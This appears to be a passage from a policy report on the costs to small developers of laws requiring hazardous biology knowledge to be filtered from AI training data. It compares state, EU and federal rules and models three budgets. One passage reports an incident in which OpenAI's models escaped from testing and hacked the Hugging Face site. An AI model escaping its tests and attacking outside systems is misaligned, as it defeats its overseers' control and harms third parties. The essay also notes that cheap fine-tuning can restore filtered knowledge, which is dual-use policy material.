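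On about 300 synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Real conversations were less clear-cut. Anthropic paid for the engineering and American taxpayers paid for the agency's experts, but Anthropic did not give the costs in its August 2025 announcement.

Anthropic uses the classifier on conversations with Claude and has not published it. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are mostly very large companies. That could help other companies build their own versions, but it does little for universities or volunteer projects, which don't belong to the forum and have no relationship with the NNSA.

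The classifier also screens conversations rather than training data. It runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could run it without the classifier. The agency's list of warning signs would be more useful to small developers, because a language model can apply written criteria to training documents too. EleutherAI used Llama 3.3 to label web pages in much this way.

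The NNSA would have good reason not to publish such a list, since an attacker might learn from it what to look for. The agency could instead give it to one or two trusted organisations that clean corpora for everyone else. Small developers could then train on the cleaned text without seeing the list or contacting the agency.

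## Would a removal requirement keep small developers out?

As of late 2026, none of the main AI safety laws requires developers to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. They require large developers to assess, reduce and report risks, but let them choose how. Whether a removal requirement would shut out small developers would depend mainly on how legislators wrote it. In the calculations below, a university's project costs about 6% more if it can comply by running a shared biology filter and a cheap test, but almost 90% more if it has to label data for a new subject, build its own filter and defend the result to a regulator.

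### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses. A developer that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, applying mitigations and using outside evaluators. Either filtering or refusal training would count as a mitigation.

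The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons but excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. EleutherAI's filter targets mostly published science, so much of what it removes might fall under that exclusion. A legislature that wanted developers to remove such material would need a broader definition.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. A start-up that downloads a huge model and trains it for a few hours would probably not count as a frontier developer. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also accepted that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

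New York's RAISE Act is similar. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it covers companies with over $500 million in revenue. They must register by 1 January 2027 and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 follows in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

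The EU's AI Act applies to smaller developers too. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a model that can generate language generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also test it adversarially, mitigate serious risks and report serious incidents. GovAI notes that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk. The voluntary code of practice lists training-data filtering as an example of a mitigation but doesn't require it.

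The EU exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open licence from its documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses a systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original.

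The US federal review is voluntary and covers cybersecurity, not biology. Three people familiar with the policy said the review would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the exemption covers models made by US companies. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that exempt models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

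A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also includes duties to publish risk frameworks and report on them, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). BillTrack50 reports that the largest developers would also need ongoing assessments by licensed outside organisations, and that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That power comes closest to a removal requirement, because a developer might remove the dangerous knowledge to get an order lifted. However, the order itself would apply to the model's release or development, not to the knowledge it contains.

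No government seems to have estimated the cost of removing hazardous knowledge from AI models. The nearest official figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's price. But the estimate covers applications such as hiring software, and it predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

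### The argument that it would

Mozilla's complaint about fixed costs applies especially to labeling. Hiring two experts to read 2,000 documents costs the same whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. A large laboratory already employs biosecurity specialists and lawyers, while a volunteer project has to find them or leave the subject out.

Legal uncertainty could cost a small developer more than the filter. EleutherAI's best filter removed only about half of the knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures, which a regulator could judge a success or a failure. If the law required developers to remove hazardous biology knowledge without specifying how much, a small firm wouldn't know whether it had complied until somebody challenged it, after it had spent its training budget.

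Rules also tend to assume that one company controls a product from start to finish. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives the example of a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages when they set up accounts. Volunteers maintain some versions of Linux, and these may have no central accounts. Legislators rewrote the law after open-source groups objected. Slater takes this as evidence that good solutions are possible, but also that open projects need technical and legal expertise to get them. He asks for duties that match what each developer knows and controls, not for a general exemption.

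Liability makes the problem worse for developers who publish weights. David Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under new EU strict liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026, an injured person will not have to prove that the maker of defective software was negligent. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would protect a volunteer project but perhaps not a start-up that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

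Under those rules, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. If a removal requirement were vague, a start-up whose filter missed some documents could face a damages claim as well as a fine, even if a stranger had retrained the model. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a model that helped an attacker as a defective product, but a small firm might have trouble insuring against the possibility.

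Large companies also help to write the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of a confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports Sacks's response that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House showed its review framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unpublished.

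A filtering standard could keep small developers out even if no company intended to harm its rivals. If the people who wrote it had only worked at a leading laboratory, they might assume that every developer has a red team of biologists and enough money to pretrain a model twice.

The evidence so far only partly supports the suspicion that incumbents want strict rules. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology companies lobbied successfully to weaken SB 53 before it passed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticises Anthropic's draft for being too lenient and for serving the company's business interests. Incumbents seem to have put more effort into reducing their own obligations than into burdening others. Small developers could still lose if the rules that survive are the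 ones that large companies find easy to meet.

### The reply

Supporters of filtering argue that it is affordable because it takes less than 1% of the operations needed to pretrain a model like EleutherAI's, and a smaller share for larger models. This is a reasonable argument for a well-funded start-up but a weak one for a university training a very small model, where the share would be larger. The figure also excludes the cost of labelling data, testing and legal advice.

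They also reply that withholding models excludes far more people than filtering does. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights help competition by reducing the computing, capital and time that a newcomer needs, and by weakening the dominance of a few rich firms. A start-up that adapts published models loses its whole business if nobody publishes them.

Hosted models are an unreliable substitute for downloadable ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Nobody could have switched off a filtered model that users had already downloaded.

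This second answer works only if the model would otherwise stay private. If a model is so capable that its developer or a government would hold it back, a removal requirement offers a way to publish it. But nobody is proposing to withhold a university's 1-billion-parameter model. The university would publish it unfiltered without the requirement, so the requirement only adds expense. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because one is thinking of models that would be withheld and the other of models that would be published anyway.

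### Three budgets

The calculations below cover three developers. A university trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, with one researcher working for a year. A start-up trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, with ten staff for a year at $200,000 each. A small firm takes a published 6.9-billion-parameter model and trains it on 300 million tokens of its own documents, with two engineers working for three months. The computing costs are based on EleutherAI's training speed and a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, and the staff costs are guesses.

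| | University | Start-up | Adapting firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training, computing | $6,200 | $2.04 million | $25 |
| Staff | $80,000 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Project total | $86,200 | $4.04 million | $100,000 |

Under a light version of the requirement, the developer runs an existing biology filter efficiently and does a basic test. This takes an engineer a week at either the university or the start-up. The firm only has to screen its own documents and rerun a benchmark, which takes a day.

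Under a heavy version of the requirement, the developer has to cover a new subject without shared tools. It buys its own labels, filters at the slower speed that EleutherAI achieved, hires biologists to test the model, and pays for 40 hours of legal work at $300 an hour. It can't filter the data behind a model that somebody else has already trained, so it attempts unlearning on that model instead.

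| | University | Start-up | Adapting firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Light version* | | | |
| Running the filter | $1,000 | $11,400 | $4 |
| Engineer | $4,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Computing for tests | $500 | $2,200 | $5 |
| Total | $5,500 | $17,600 | About $800 |
| Share of project | 6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| *Heavy version* | | | |
| Expert labels | $33,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Setting up the filter, or unlearning | $2,500 | $2,500 | $700 |
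| Running the filter | $7,900 | $86,000 | None |
| Engineer | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Full testing programme | $16,500 | $18,200 | $16,500 |
| Legal work | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $75,900 | $155,700 | $66,200 |
| Share of project | 88% | 4% | 66% |

The start-up could afford either version of the requirement. The university and the firm could afford the light version but probably not the heavy one, so whether a requirement would keep small developers out depends on its design. Running the filter is never the largest cost for the university or the firm. Under the heavy version, most of their money goes to experts, engineers and lawyers.

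The percentages depend on which costs are counted as part of the project. The light version adds 89% to what the university spends on training computing, and an opponent could accurately quote that figure. But salaries are also a real cost, and in most academic projects they are much larger than the cost of computing. A volunteer project pays no salaries, so if a volunteer also did the engineering, the light version would add $1,500 in cash to a $6,200 training run, or 24%.

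Uncertainty about whether a regulator will accept its filter is a bigger financial risk to the start-up than the cost of filtering. If a regulator rejected the filter after training, the company might have to spend another $2 million. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of about $100,000, nearly six times the cost of the light version. Such a company would gain more from a regulator clearly stating that a particular filter is good enough than from getting a filter for free.

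If the law requires the knowledge to stay removed, the firm's position is worse than the table suggests, because unlearning is easy to reverse. Training a filtered base model instead would cost $43,000 in computing for a modest model and over $1 million for a strong one. Such a requirement would effectively ban adapting models unless someone else had already published a suitable filtered one.

### Who pays and what slips through

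| Design | Who pays | What slips through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | A few leading laboratories | Most Claude models of 2026 |
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | Leading laboratories and the richest start-ups | Efficient smaller models and most biological models |
| Revenue threshold | Established companies | Rich newcomers and non-profits |
| Capability threshold | Everyone for a first test, few for the rest | Knowledge that only fine-tuning reveals |
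| Duty on base-model makers | Whoever pretrains | Firms that train the knowledge back in |
| Duty on dataset publishers | Often non-profits | Developers with private data |
| Approved shared filter | Its builders, with small running costs for users | Whatever that filter misses |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Developers who ignore the free tools |

If a removal requirement applied only above a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, any developer it covered could afford a filter, since at EleutherAI's speed that much computing costs about $19 million or $190 million. The start-up above uses about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the lower threshold, and the university uses about 3.3 × 10^21. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using such thresholds to identify models that need notification and evaluation, but recommends choosing mitigations based on the evaluation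 results instead.

A removal requirement with SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would have exempted most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models could still have used more.

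Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave another reason to lower the threshold. He said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked the model-sharing site. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10^25 might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

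A threshold of 10^25 operations would still miss important open-weight models. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss-120b lists 2.1 million H100-hours of training, which is about 3 × 10^24 operations at EleutherAI's speed. OpenAI considered that model risky enough to test before release by training it on biology as an attacker might. The largest version of Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 might not apply to Evo 2 at any size, because the law covers only models designed for general use. In 2023 an order from the Biden administration set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2 but not a 3-billion-parameter protein model. The Trump administration revoked the order in 2025.

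A fixed computing threshold can also become both too strict for start-ups and too lax for dangerous models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which supports Sacks's point that the threshold will catch more companies over time. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Developers are also getting more ability from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that reasoning training could let a future model far exceed the abilities that a threshold was meant to catch, with a fraction of the computing.

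Adding a revenue or spending test fixes the first of those problems. Anthropic's June framework has such a test. If the October draft kept it, as Anthropic's description of the draft implies, it would cover few start-ups and Sacks's warning would be exaggerated. The FRONTIER Act similarly ties coverage to research spending. One of its sponsors says in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that this limits the bill to a handful of companies.

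A developer's revenue indicates how much it can pay but has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A non-profit with no income could publish a hazardous model, as could a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act would let a regulator raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. The summary includes no power to lower them, which the regulator would need if small models became dangerous.

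It makes more sense to set a capability threshold, requiring removal only for models with hazardous abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that this would force every start-up to run expensive evaluations on every model. Expert red-teaming is expensive, but a developer could start with about $500 of tests and stop if its model scored low.

Timing is a harder problem, because a developer has to filter before training, when there is no model to test. It can estimate the result from a similar published model or a small trial, but if the estimate is wrong, it might have to train again. With a computing threshold, the developer would at least know in advance whether it had to filter.

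If the law required a low score on WMDP-Bio, developers could comply most cheaply by spending a few dollars on unlearning, which lowers the score but is easy to reverse. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* warns that computing thresholds encourage developers to game the number instead of reducing the risk, and a test score would have the same weakness. A legislature that wanted more durable protection would have to require filtering specifically, or test every model after adversarial fine-tuning.

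Slater's principle seems to place the duty to remove hazardous text on whoever pretrains the model, because only that developer chooses the pretraining data. Filtering costs a small share of that developer's large budget, and every firm that later adapts the model benefits for free. Those firms would be responsible only for the text they add.

The EU's rule on modified models would be a poor way to decide when a firm that adapts a model takes on more responsibility, because it depends on how much training the firm adds. Reaching the threshold, a third of the original training, would cost about $680,000 for the start-up's model. Fine-tuning that model on as much biology text as EleutherAI used in its longest attack would cost about $220, so a firm could restore the hazardous knowledge without coming close to becoming the model's legal provider. A better trigger would be the content of the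 new data, so that a firm would take on new duties for fine-tuning on virology papers but not on customer-service transcripts.

**Duties on dataset publishers.** Filtering a public corpus once is the cheapest arrangement, but the publisher is often a non-profit that gives the data away. If the law required it to filter a corpus like FineWeb, at a cost of up to $215,000, it might stop publishing. Small developers would suffer most, since large companies can collect their own web pages. A duty on publishers would therefore work only if someone else paid for the filtering.

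A regulator could publish a list of acceptable filters and treat any developer that runs one as compliant. This addresses the start-up's $100,000 problem, because the developer knows before training that its filter is good enough. SB 53 already does something similar for paperwork by treating a developer as compliant if it puts the required information in its usual model documentation.

The danger is that nobody would have a legal reason to use a better filter than the approved one, and an approved filter that misses half the hazardous documents would protect its users from fines just as well as a good one. The regulator would need to retest the filter every year or two and let approval expire. It would also have to stop the largest companies from choosing a filter that only they can run efficiently, for example by publishing how many GPU-hours each candidate needs on a standard corpus. California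 still has similar choices to make about SB 53 itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover as one of the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

**Public funding.** A government could fund filtering for a sum that is small by its standards. Labels for three subjects at the biology price of $33,000 each, computing to set up three filters, and three passes over both DCLM and FineWeb would cost about $900,000 at EleutherAI's speed. Chip Dispatch reports that New York's governor has launched an AI research centre with $55 million, more than 60 times as much. Chemical and nuclear labels would probably cost several times as much as biology labels, but the total would still be modest.

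SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it. Such a cluster could run the filters and publish the cleaned corpora, which would help universities more than free GPU-hours that each of them had to learn to use.

The fairest combination of these designs would put the duty on developers who pretrain capable models, let them comply by using a publicly funded filter, and make firms that adapt existing models responsible only for their own data. The university would pay for a basic test and perhaps a few days of an engineer's time, and the firm would pay about $800. A determined person could still fine-tune the hazardous knowledge back into a published model, and none of the designs in the table prevents that.

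### Developers beyond the rule's reach

A national law binds only some of the people who publish models. The EU's Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but Europeans can still download weights posted abroad. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model without a filter, domestic developers have paid for a filter that protects almost nobody. This partly explains American reluctance. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe an administration that wants to control security risks without losing the technology race to China.

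Khawam argues that export controls can still work on open-weight models if they are applied at the right chokepoints. For a removal requirement, the obvious chokepoint is the hosting site. Most people find open-weight models through a few large platforms, which could ask the developer of any capable new model whether it filtered the training data and which filter it used. The same questions would apply equally to a firm in Hangzhou and one in Boston. Tse and colleagues assign hosting platforms some of the responsibility for intermediate-risk models. People could still copy an unfiltered model from somewhere else, but it would take more effort, and fewer casual users would come across it.

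Foreign developers may also filter voluntarily. Tse and colleagues, writing for a Chinese developer among others, call filtering one of the most durable defences available. Their framework also describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. One company's cautious release is weak evidence that others will pay for filters, especially if customers prefer models that know more.

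Models trained on a stronger model's outputs can escape a domestic rule as well. Suppose a start-up has a large model write 10 billion tokens of answers and trains a small model on them. The EU's Act counts the computing used to generate that text, but the amount is small. A large model that uses 41 billion parameters for each token, as Inkling does, would need about 8 × 10^20 operations to write it, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The computing used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total.

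A small model trained on text from a hosted model that refuses dangerous questions learns little about hazardous subjects, because the hosted model's developer has in effect filtered the answers. It could learn much more from an open-weight model without refusals. The simplest rule would require developers to run the same filter over generated text as over their other training data, which would cost about $140 for 10 billion tokens even at EleutherAI's speed. An honest start-up could easily comply, but a regulator would find it hard to check, since nobody outside the company sees the text.

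A legislature could also exempt a developer from filtering whenever an equally capable unfiltered model is already free to download. That would spare small developers the expense of filtering that protects no one. But the least careful developer in the world would then set the standard for everyone else, and once that developer's weights were public, no later law could raise the standard for models of the same ability.
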